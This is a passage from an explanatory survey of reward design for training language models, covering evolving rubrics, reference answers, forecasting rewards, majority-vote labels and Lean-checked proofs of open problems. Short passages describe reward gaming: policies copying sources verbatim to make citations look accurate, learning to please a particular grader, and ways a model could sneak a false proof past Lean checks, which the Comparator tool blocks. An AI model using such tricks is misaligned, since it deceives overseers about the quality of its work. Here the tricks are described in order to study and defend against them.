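OnlineRubrics discards its new criteria after each update, while DR Tulu keeps the useful ones. Before training, DR Tulu also searches the web for each question and has GPT-4.1 write initial criteria from the documents. These initial criteria stay in use throughout training.

At each step, GPT-4.1 also reads several of the policy's reports and the searches behind them. It writes positive criteria for strengths or relevant facts that the rubric lacks, and negative criteria for faults such as copying retrieved passages word for word to make the citations look accurate. GPT-4.1-mini then grades the reports. The method drops any added criterion on which all the reports score the same. Of the rest, it keeps a limited number whose scores have the largest standard deviations.

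Shao and colleagues compared this with training on the initial criteria alone. Over 2,500 steps, the evolving criteria raised the average score on three benchmarks by up to 2 points. The gap widened during training, as it would if the fixed criteria were becoming less useful. But the complete training run raised the average on four benchmarks by nearly 12 points, so updating the criteria probably accounted for only a small part of the improvement.

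In another experiment, they trained policies for 500 steps with different fixed rubrics. The average score rose from 54.7 before training to 56.7 with criteria written using search results, and to 55.6 with criteria that the model wrote from memory. Current documents seem to help, but they also contain obscure facts that the model never learned, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of out-of-date knowledge.

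If a policy can search, an outdated reference may do more harm as the policy improves. Suppose a medical guideline changes after someone writes the answer key. The better the policy gets at finding the new guideline, the more often the grader will reject its answer. Correcting the key may not be enough, since some graders rely on what they learned in training when a reference contradicts it. DR Tulu's fresh searches can add criteria based on the new facts, but its initial criteria remain even if they have become wrong.

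### Adding renewal to an answer key

Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning*, applied a similar method to questions about recordings of speech, music and other sounds. These questions have known answers, so the policy earns a reward for choosing the right one. The rubric adds a reward for good reasoning, which includes relying on sounds that are actually in the recording.

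The AudioRubrics method uses Gemini 3.1 Pro to write the criteria and apply them. Before training, Gemini receives each recording with its question and correct answer, and writes one criterion for each of several aspects of good reasoning. During training, it reads eight responses, proposes new criteria and judges all eight. The method discards every criterion that all eight responses meet or all eight fail. It keeps the criteria that divide the responses most evenly, and Gemini gives them new weights.

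Here, discarding criteria can change what the policy learns, because the rubric is only part of the reward. The weights of the remaining criteria always add up to 1, so removing some makes the others count for more relative to getting the answer right.

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Omni-7B and added one part of the method at a time. The table shows accuracy on three benchmarks.

| Training | MMAU | MMAR | MMSU |
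|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.2% | 56.7% | 60.6% |
| Reward for correct answers | 75.2% | 62.2% | 63.1% |
| Fixed rubric added | 76.2% | 63.6% | 65.4% |
| Evolving rubric instead | 77.2% | 64.6% | 65.2% |
| Penalty for long reasoning added | 78.0% | 65.8% | 65.9% |

Replacing the fixed rubric with an evolving one raised two scores by a point and lowered the third by 0.2. MMAU and MMAR have 1,000 questions each, so a point is ten questions, and a difference that small could be due to chance. Most of the improvement came from the answer key.

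Renewal supplied about 35% of the criteria early in training and about 60% at the end. This suggests that the policy was exhausting the original criteria, although it doesn't show that the replacements were better.

Selecting criteria by how much the verdicts differ also favors criteria so vague that the grader guesses, because guessing splits the responses almost evenly. A large standard deviation can mean that the responses differ or that the grader is unreliable. To tell these apart, a developer could grade the same responses twice and drop criteria on which the verdicts change.

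Discarding criteria can also let old faults return. AudioRubrics removes a criterion once all eight responses meet it. If the policy later stops meeting that criterion, its reward doesn't fall unless Gemini writes the criterion again. DR Tulu avoids this for its initial criteria by keeping them permanently. It seems safer to keep a criterion such as advising someone with chest pain to call emergency services, even when every response already meets it.

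### Changing the weights instead of the criteria

A developer can also keep the rubric and change how much each criterion counts in training. Tyagi, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally* that many criteria that are important to people are currently of little use for training, because the policy always meets them or cannot yet meet them. Their method, POW3R, gives more weight to criteria on which the policy's current responses differ. Evaluation still uses the original human weights.

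Suppose eight responses differ on only two criteria, accuracy with a weight of 5 and layout with a weight of 1. If seven responses meet the accuracy criterion and four meet the layout criterion, a method that favours criteria on which responses differ most will raise the weight of layout relative to accuracy. The policy may then learn layout faster, but if the reweighting goes too far, layout will improve at the expense of accuracy. A developer can notice this by keeping the human weights for evaluation.

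Tyagi and colleagues tested POW3R with three starting models on two datasets, one of which included images. It did better than ordinary GRPO in 24 of 30 comparisons, and GRPO needed 2.5 to 4 times as many steps to reach the same level. One measure was the share of prompts whose response met every required criterion. However, POW3R can't reward or penalise anything the rubric doesn't mention.

Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, borrow a method that examiners use to compare test questions. They model the chance that a response meets a criterion as:

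P(meets the criterion) = F(a × (z − b))

z is the overall quality of the response, b is the difficulty of the criterion, and a is how sharply the criterion separates good responses from poor ones. F rises smoothly from 0 to 1. A small network predicts a and b from the prompt and the criterion, and keeps learning from new verdicts during training. The reward is the value of z that best fits all the verdicts on a response, after allowing for how common each level of quality is. Two responses with the same number of points can therefore get different rewards.

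With Qwen3.5-4B as the policy and GPT-5.5 as the grader, the method met 1.7 percentage points more of the criteria than ordinary GRPO, averaged over four datasets. Yazdani and colleagues ran each condition once. They also compared a difficulty-predicting network that kept learning with a frozen one. Continued learning raised the correlation between predicted difficulty and the policy's success at the next step by only 1.7 points on a scale of 100, so the original estimates seem to have gone out of date slowly.

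The model assumes that better responses are more likely to meet every criterion, so it fits poorly when qualities conflict. For example, medical responses became more complete but less accurate, and a single value for quality can't represent that trade-off.

### Training the rubric writer and the grader

The methods above use existing models to write criteria. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead train a rubric writer and a grader to work together. Both start as copies of Qwen3-8B and are trained on pairs of responses in which the preferred one is labeled.

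Rubric-ARM trains a rubric writer and a grader in turns, after both have learned from examples of rubrics and judgments. First the writer stays fixed while the grader learns to choose the preferred response using the writer's rubrics. Then the grader stays fixed while the writer learns to produce rubrics that lead the grader to the right choice. If both changed at once, a wrong choice could come from a bad rubric or a bad reading of a good one, and each model would have to adapt to another that kept changing. Xu and colleagues train the grader first because, by their mathematical argument, the writer's updates are noisier early on.

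The writer is given only the prompt, so it can't describe whichever response has the better label. But if the labels favour long answers, both models can learn the same preference.

| Rubric writer and grader | Average accuracy on preference tests |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B without further training | 58.9% |
| Two models trained separately on examples | 70.1% |
| Rubric-ARM | 74.8% |
| GPT-4.1-mini as writer, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as grader | 71.3% |

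Training can therefore make a small rubric writer and grader better at this job than two commercial models. This suggests that a model need not be very capable to write useful rubrics, although much of the judgement here came from the preference labels.

Xu and colleagues finish training Rubric-ARM's rubric writer and grader before using them to train a policy, so the criteria are not kept up to date as the policy changes. If the policy develops a fault absent from the original response pairs, neither model will have been trained on it. Updating the models would require new pairs from the current policy and someone to label them.

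### How able the rubric writer has to be

People could write new criteria after seeing what a policy does, but not fast enough for methods that revise rubrics at every step. OnlineRubrics, DR Tulu and AudioRubrics all use language models to make these revisions. If the writer must be at least as capable as the policy, updating rubrics brings back the need for a strong supervisor, which prepared grading material was supposed to remove.

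Shao and colleagues tested this by replacing both GPT models with Qwen3-8B, the model from which they had made the policy. By then, the policy had learned from examples by GPT-5 and was much better at the task. It averaged about 54 on four benchmarks, while Qwen3-8B with the same search tools averaged 31.9. These are the results after 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning:

| Benchmark | Before | Qwen3-8B writes and grades | GPT-4.1 writes, GPT-4.1-mini grades |
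|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific literature | 72.3 | 85.3 | 85.8 |
| HealthBench | 38.1 | 39.7 | 42.2 |
| ResearchQA | 68.5 | 69.2 | 70.2 |
| DeepResearchBench | 39.0 | 39.1 | 40.1 |

The average with Qwen3-8B was only 1.3 points lower, and Shao and colleagues conclude that the method doesn't need a stronger model. But almost all the improvement with Qwen3-8B came on the scientific literature benchmark. On the other three, the gains were 1.6, 0.7 and 0.1 points, less than half of those with the GPT models.

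The policy also had help from stronger models, since about 4,000 of its roughly 9,000 training prompts came with the rubrics that Gunjal and colleagues had obtained from GPT-4o and o3-mini. The experiment had no run in which Qwen3-8B graded on fixed criteria alone, so it can't show whether Qwen3-8B's new criteria added anything.

AudioRubrics gave the opposite result. When Yu and colleagues replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with GPT-audio-1.5, the policy did worse than one trained only on correct answers, even though GPT-audio-1.5's own accuracy was within half a point of the answer-trained policy's on MMAU and MMSU and about ten points higher on MMAR.

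The two studies' different baselines may explain much of the conflict. Shao and colleagues compared their weak writer with no reinforcement learning, so even a rough reward could help. Yu and colleagues added theirs to a reliable answer key, whose good reward it could dilute. Both studies also changed the writer and the grader together, so the audio policy may have suffered from bad criteria, as Yu and colleagues suggest, or from bad verdicts on reasonable ones.

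The information available to a rubric writer probably matters as well as its ability. A model that compares two reports with retrieved documents can find an error it would have missed from memory. A writer that sees only the policy's answers may accept a confident false claim as new knowledge and turn it into a criterion, and the grader would then reward other responses for repeating it. Shan and Shao warn that such feedback loops can arise when the rubric and policy change together, and that criteria can drift from their original purpose. In MetaRubric, Fan and Yoon try to limit drift by revising criteria in response to the policy's errors while preserving what the initial rubric was meant to require.

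### Measuring progress with a fixed test

When criteria change during training, the reward no longer measures progress. Suppose a policy meets six of ten criteria and scores 0.6. Later it meets all ten, and the method replaces them with ten harder ones, of which it meets five. The reward has fallen to 0.5 although the policy has improved. The reward can also rise while the policy gets worse, if the writer starts to produce easier criteria. AudioRubrics makes the rubric score especially hard to interpret because it removes every criterion that all the responses meet, so the average score on the remaining criteria can't reach 1, however good the policy becomes.

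Shao and colleagues found that a higher training reward did not necessarily mean better benchmark results. Some benchmark scores looked flat at first and rose only with longer training. A developer who used the reward to decide when to stop training, or which version to keep, could easily choose wrongly.

The main argument for keeping a fixed set of prompts and criteria out of training is that it lets researchers compare methods by the same standard. Rezaei and colleagues tested their policies on fixed, human-written rubrics and found that comparing pairs added little there. They could not have compared the methods if they had scored each policy on its own changing criteria. A fixed test also prevents a method that renews grading material from appearing successful only because the standard changed.

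The test needs different prompts as well as different criteria, because a policy can memorise answers to its training prompts. It should also use a grader the policy has not learned to mislead, and include a few comparisons of whole responses made without a rubric.

A fixed test can go out of date in the same four ways as training material. Its advantage is that a developer can replace it between training runs instead of during one. If the developer scores the same policies on both the old and new tests before retiring the old one, they can tell how much of a later change in scores comes from the new test.

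## Where answers come from when no expert has them

Every method for writing or updating grading material needs a writer who can still recognise a better answer. If the policy becomes more capable than the people and models that write this material, a reference answer can start to limit how much the policy improves.

### When the response is better than the reference

If a question has one definite answer, the reference limits the policy only when it is wrong. Wrong references, like faulty tests, cause a larger share of the rejections as the policy improves. Suppose an answer key is right on 90% of questions and the policy on 95%, and their errors are independent and never give the same wrong answer. A grader that compares answers perfectly will reject 14.5% of the policy's answers, and about two thirds of those rejected answers will be right.

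For open-ended questions, even a correct reference can do harm. Suppose 12 of 16 responses follow the reference's approach and earn 1.0, while four take a better approach and earn 0.9 because they look different. Under GRPO, those four each get an advantage of −1.73, so the policy learns to avoid the better approach. As with a nearly exhausted rubric, a much smaller deduction would have the same effect.

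*Gained In Translation* (Sutawika, Swamy and colleagues, 2026), a study of reasoning in many languages, measures a case in which a correct reference misled a grader. The researchers had GPT-4o-mini choose between two responses to the same problem. When they gave it an English reference answer, they told it to pick the response closest in meaning to that answer. They recombined reasoning and final answers from correct and incorrect responses to test the grader on each part separately.

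| What the two responses contain | Accuracy with the reference | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|
| One has correct reasoning and a correct answer, the other has neither | 85.8% | 76.4% |
| Both have the correct answer, but only one has correct reasoning | 77.2% | 81.1% |
| Both have a wrong answer, but one has correct reasoning | 59.9% | 46.5% |

The reference helped in two of the three comparisons, but it lowered accuracy by about four points when both final answers were correct, probably because the grader judged by similarity to the reference. Sound reasoning that takes a different route can resemble the reference less than faulty reasoning that starts out the same way. The pairs were artificial, and none tested a response better than the reference, so the result is only indirect evidence of what would happen with a policy that had become better than its references.

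A developer could tell the grader to treat the reference as one good answer among many. The grader would then have to judge whether a different response is also good, which the reference was meant to make unnecessary.

### Starting from the answer

A developer can sometimes get a correct answer without having to solve the problem, by choosing the answer first and building the problem from it. For example, they can plant a fault in a working program and ask the policy to find it. The developer knows where the fault is, however hard it is to find. This works only for tasks that are easy to build this way, and planted faults may not resemble the ones programmers make by accident.

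Documents offer a broader supply of known answers. Bhattarai and colleagues use a grader that sees a source passage the policy does not. They started with about 100,000 scientific and technical documents from the US Office of Scientific and Technical Information. A language model summarised each document's main contribution and concepts, then wrote questions that make sense without the document. It gave each question a rubric of 5 to 10 weighted criteria, then added expected terms and ways to check each criterion.

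The researchers used GRPO to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on these questions. The table compares the policy before and after training.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New questions from the same collection, graded with rubrics | 26.1% | 71.7% |
| GPQA Main (multiple-choice science) | 25.2% | 33.9% |
| GPQA Diamond (a harder selection from the same test) | 24.2% | 32.3% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 50.1% | 52.9% |
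| GSM8K (school-level word problems) | 84.5% | 85.4% |

Training the same model to imitate written answers, without reinforcement learning, raised the rubric score to only 41.8%. However, GPT-OSS-20B graded both the training responses and the final test, so the policy may partly have learned to write what that grader scores highly. Bhattarai and colleagues acknowledge this, and did not have people or other models check the grader's verdicts.

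The other four tests avoid this problem because they have fixed answers. The improvements on them are much smaller and come from a single training run. On GPQA, the untrained model did no better than guessing among the four options. Some of its gain could come from handling the format better, though the scores are also consistent with some improvement in scientific reasoning.

Bhattarai and colleagues also give a reason why a rubric might make a weak grader steadier. If the grader makes independent random errors on each criterion, with variance τ², the variance of the error in the total reward is:

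variance = τ² × (sum of the squared weights) / (sum of the weights)²

With eight equally weighted criteria, this is one eighth of τ². But the errors that a policy learns to exploit are usually not independent. If a grader accepts vague statements on every criterion, adding criteria does not cancel the error.

The hidden passage can contain findings that the model writing the rubric could not have worked out, so a policy could learn to give better answers than that model would without the passage. The method can't supply an answer key for a question that no document answers, and a rubric based on a mistaken document will contain the same mistake.

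### Carrying an answer over from an easier setting

A model often answers a question correctly in English but incorrectly in Swahili. The correct answer is the same in both languages, so a developer can use the English one to grade the Swahili response. Sutawika and colleagues did this in 18 languages. They started with mathematics problems that had English solutions and used GPT-5-Nano to translate them.

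Their policy, Qwen2.5-7B, first learned to imitate the translated solutions. In the reinforcement learning that followed, it wrote eight responses to each problem. Simple programs rewarded a correct final answer, the right format and the right language. GPT-4o-mini, with the English solution in its prompt, also compared every pair of responses in both orders, which takes 56 verdicts per problem. Each response earned an additional reward equal to the share of its comparisons it won.

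Comparing pairs this way lets the policy learn from problems on which all eight final answers are wrong, as long as some responses reason better than others. The reference matters for these comparisons because, without it, GPT-4o-mini picked the better reasoning slightly less than half the time (third row of the earlier table).

These are the accuracies after each stage of training. The first two tests are in mathematics, and the other two cover reading comprehension and general knowledge.

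| Training | MGSM | MT Math100 | Belebele | Global MMLU Lite | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | 21.2% | 7.5% | 8.3% | 14.8% |
| Imitating translated solutions | 33.7% | 26.7% | 12.9% | 13.5% | 21.7% |
| Reinforcement learning with the simple checks | 65.3% | 44.5% | 68.2% | 53.2% | 57.8% |
| Simple checks and the grader with a reference | 72.5% | 56.8% | 67.5% | 50.8% | 61.9% |

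Most of the improvement came from the simple checks. These also reuse an answer from English, since the final answer to a problem is the same in every language. The grader added about four points overall, all from mathematics. In a separate comparison, policies averaged 64.6% when the grader's prompt included the English solution during training and 63.5% when it didn't. The reference therefore made a large difference to some of the grader's verdicts but only a small one to the trained policy.

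The method can bring a policy's performance in Swahili closer to its performance in English, but someone still has to supply the English answer. It also assumes that a good answer stays good in translation. That is true of algebra but often false of legal advice, because laws differ between countries.

### Waiting for the outcome

Nobody knows today whether a central bank will raise interest rates in March, but in April anyone can look it up. A developer can train a policy to forecast such events and use the outcomes as the answer key. The grader needs no forecasting skill, and experts' ability doesn't limit how good the policy can become. To avoid waiting, the developer can ask about events that happened after the policy's training data ended, provided the policy can't find later documents that reveal the answer.

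An outcome is a noisier key than the answer to a mathematics problem, because a good forecast can turn out wrong. One common way to score forecasts is by a penalty, the Brier score:

penalty = (forecast probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If an event has a true chance of 70%, a forecast of 70% has the lowest penalty on average, as this comparison with a forecast of 100% illustrates:

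| Forecast | Penalty if the event happens | Penalty if it does not | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

GRPO can undo this, even when the answer key is correct. In a group with only these two responses, dividing by the standard deviation gives the better-scoring response an advantage of 1 and the other −1, however large the difference between their scores. The overconfident forecast scores better 70% of the time, so its average advantage is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, and the policy learns to be overconfident. Without the division, its average advantage is −0.045, and training favours the accurate forecast.

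Waiting also can't settle every question about the future. Some outcomes take decades, and people see only the results of the option they chose. If a patient recovers after one treatment, nobody learns whether another would have worked better.

### Using the policy's most common answer

A developer with no outside source of answers can have the policy answer a question many times, treat its most common answer as the reference, and reward the responses that match. This resembles giving a grader a reference that it wrote itself. In earlier experiments, such references helped on questions the grader could answer and hurt on the rest.

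Suppose a policy answers a question 15 times, each time giving either the correct answer or one particular wrong answer, and we take a majority vote.

| Chance that one response is correct | Chance that the majority is correct |
|---|---|
| 60% | 79% |
| 40% | 21% |

Training makes the policy more reliable on the first question, where the label is usually right. On the second, the label is usually wrong, so the policy repeats its mistake more often after training. The method works better when the wrong responses are spread over many different answers, because the correct answer can then win the vote with much less than half of the responses.

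In both cases the responses converge, so the reward rises whether the policy improves or gets worse. A policy could even earn full reward by giving the same answer to every question. Zhu and Kang's experiment shows the same danger. When they trained a model on its own wrong answers, the training reward was much higher than with correct answers. To notice the failure, a developer would need some questions with answers obtained independently of the policy.

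Training on majority labels can make a policy almost always give an answer that it already usually gives. It can't correct a mistake that the policy makes more often than it gives the right answer, and such mistakes are likely to be common on the hardest problems.

### Open problems

If nobody has solved a problem, there may be no document, easier version or future event that supplies the answer. Unless a program can check the work, grading again depends on how well the grader or a human expert can judge it unaided.

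Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs. A small program called the kernel checks every logical step. The kernel could not find a difficult proof itself, but it can check one written by a far more capable system, as long as someone has stated the problem correctly in Lean.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test built on this approach. The mathematician Thomas Bloom chose 68 unsolved problems that Paul Erdős had posed or popularised, and a model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean. Other mathematicians and programmers had already written 50 of the formal statements. An AI system wrote the other 18, and Bloom reviewed them. Epoch warns that some may still contain errors.

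The checker also has to withstand cheating. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom list several ways a model could get a false proof accepted. It could prove a similar but easier statement, change a definition so that the statement becomes trivial, or assume the result as an extra axiom. A program called Comparator blocks these by comparing the submission with a trusted copy of the statement and its definitions. It also allows only Lean's three standard axioms and rechecks the whole proof with the kernel in an environment the model can't alter.

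Epoch gave five models one attempt at each of the 68 problems, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four solved none. In further attempts with larger budgets and various set-ups, Astra solved three more.

| Problem | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 |

All 172 attempts on the remaining problems failed. This was an evaluation, but it suggests that a policy would learn little from training on such problems, even with a perfect grader, because it would hardly ever earn a reward. Under GRPO, a policy learns from a problem only if some attempts succeed and others fail, and that happened on three problems. At 300 dollars an attempt, a training step with 512 responses could cost more than 150,000 dollars.

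Requiring a formal proof also makes the task harder. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem, the written proof took 18 pages, while a later version in Lean took 1.2 million lines. Most of the extra work went into proving a known result that Lean's library did not yet contain. A policy could find a correct argument and still earn no reward because it couldn't finish translating it into Lean.

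Other tests of open problems don't need Lean because they ask for an object that is hard to find but easy to check, such as a graph with certain properties. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that most open problems ask for a general proof instead. Some checking programs have also been faulty. In July 2026, the maintainers of one test removed two problems because their checking programs could not reliably recognise correct solutions.

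### When people have to check the proofs

Ordinary written proofs need expert readers. In the second round of First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on unpublished research problems, thirty referees reviewed 39 submissions, with two or three referees per submission. Although these problems already had solutions, the organisers would need to repeat the review for every new system. Experts can also be confident in a proof that is wrong. dig.watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that OpenAI considered at least five of its ten attempts at an earlier set of First Proof problems likely to be correct, but that one attempt it had been confident about was wrong.

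Training a model requires far more grading than testing it. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who said of long competition proofs in June 2025, "You can't hire enough humans to grade those". The following month, an OpenAI model reached gold-medal standard on such problems, with three former medallists grading its proofs. The shortage of graders is worse for research proofs, because few people are qualified to grade them.

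OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics manuscripts on 6 October 2026 showed that a model can produce results faster than reviewers can check them. The manuscripts cover 372 groups of results from about 4,000 problems, and OpenAI said that results without a Lean proof could contain errors, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) put the share with a complete Lean proof at 42% and added that, four days after the release, nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

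The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error in one also affected the other two, and revised 14 more. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits an internal audit with finding the error, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. An unaided grader used to train a policy on problems like these would have to catch such errors.

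Checking has been slow. The release includes a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. In late November, 72news.ru's *FT* (2026) reported that nobody had verified this proof and quoted a number theorist who doubted that anyone understood it. OpenAI has also announced a 1,147-page proof about Yang-Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that OpenAI is withholding the proof while five physicists decide what to do with it, and that the physicists want to be convinced it is correct before releasing it.

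### What a formal check leaves open

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with the company's Claude model. The proof is much longer, at 17 million lines of Lean, and it passed its checks within a day.

The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day, explaining that dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proves the intended statement, and several separately written checkers had accepted every step. It helped that experts had already written and vetted a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis for Lean's library. For a less famous problem, someone who understands the subject has to write the statement first, and a mistake in it would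 let a valid proof of the wrong claim pass.

A formal check also covers only the formal proof. OpenAI published its September solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid motion, as both a paper and a Lean proof. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the two don't correspond, so the Lean check can't show that the paper's argument is right. Hansen thinks the Lean version solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

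Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, ran his own checks of the Riemann proof and found no errors. He has also been writing an explanation of it with the help of several AI models. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, says the 265-page draft still rests on thirteen hypotheses it does not prove. A policy trained only on whether Lean's check passes would earn the same reward for this proof as for one that people could follow.
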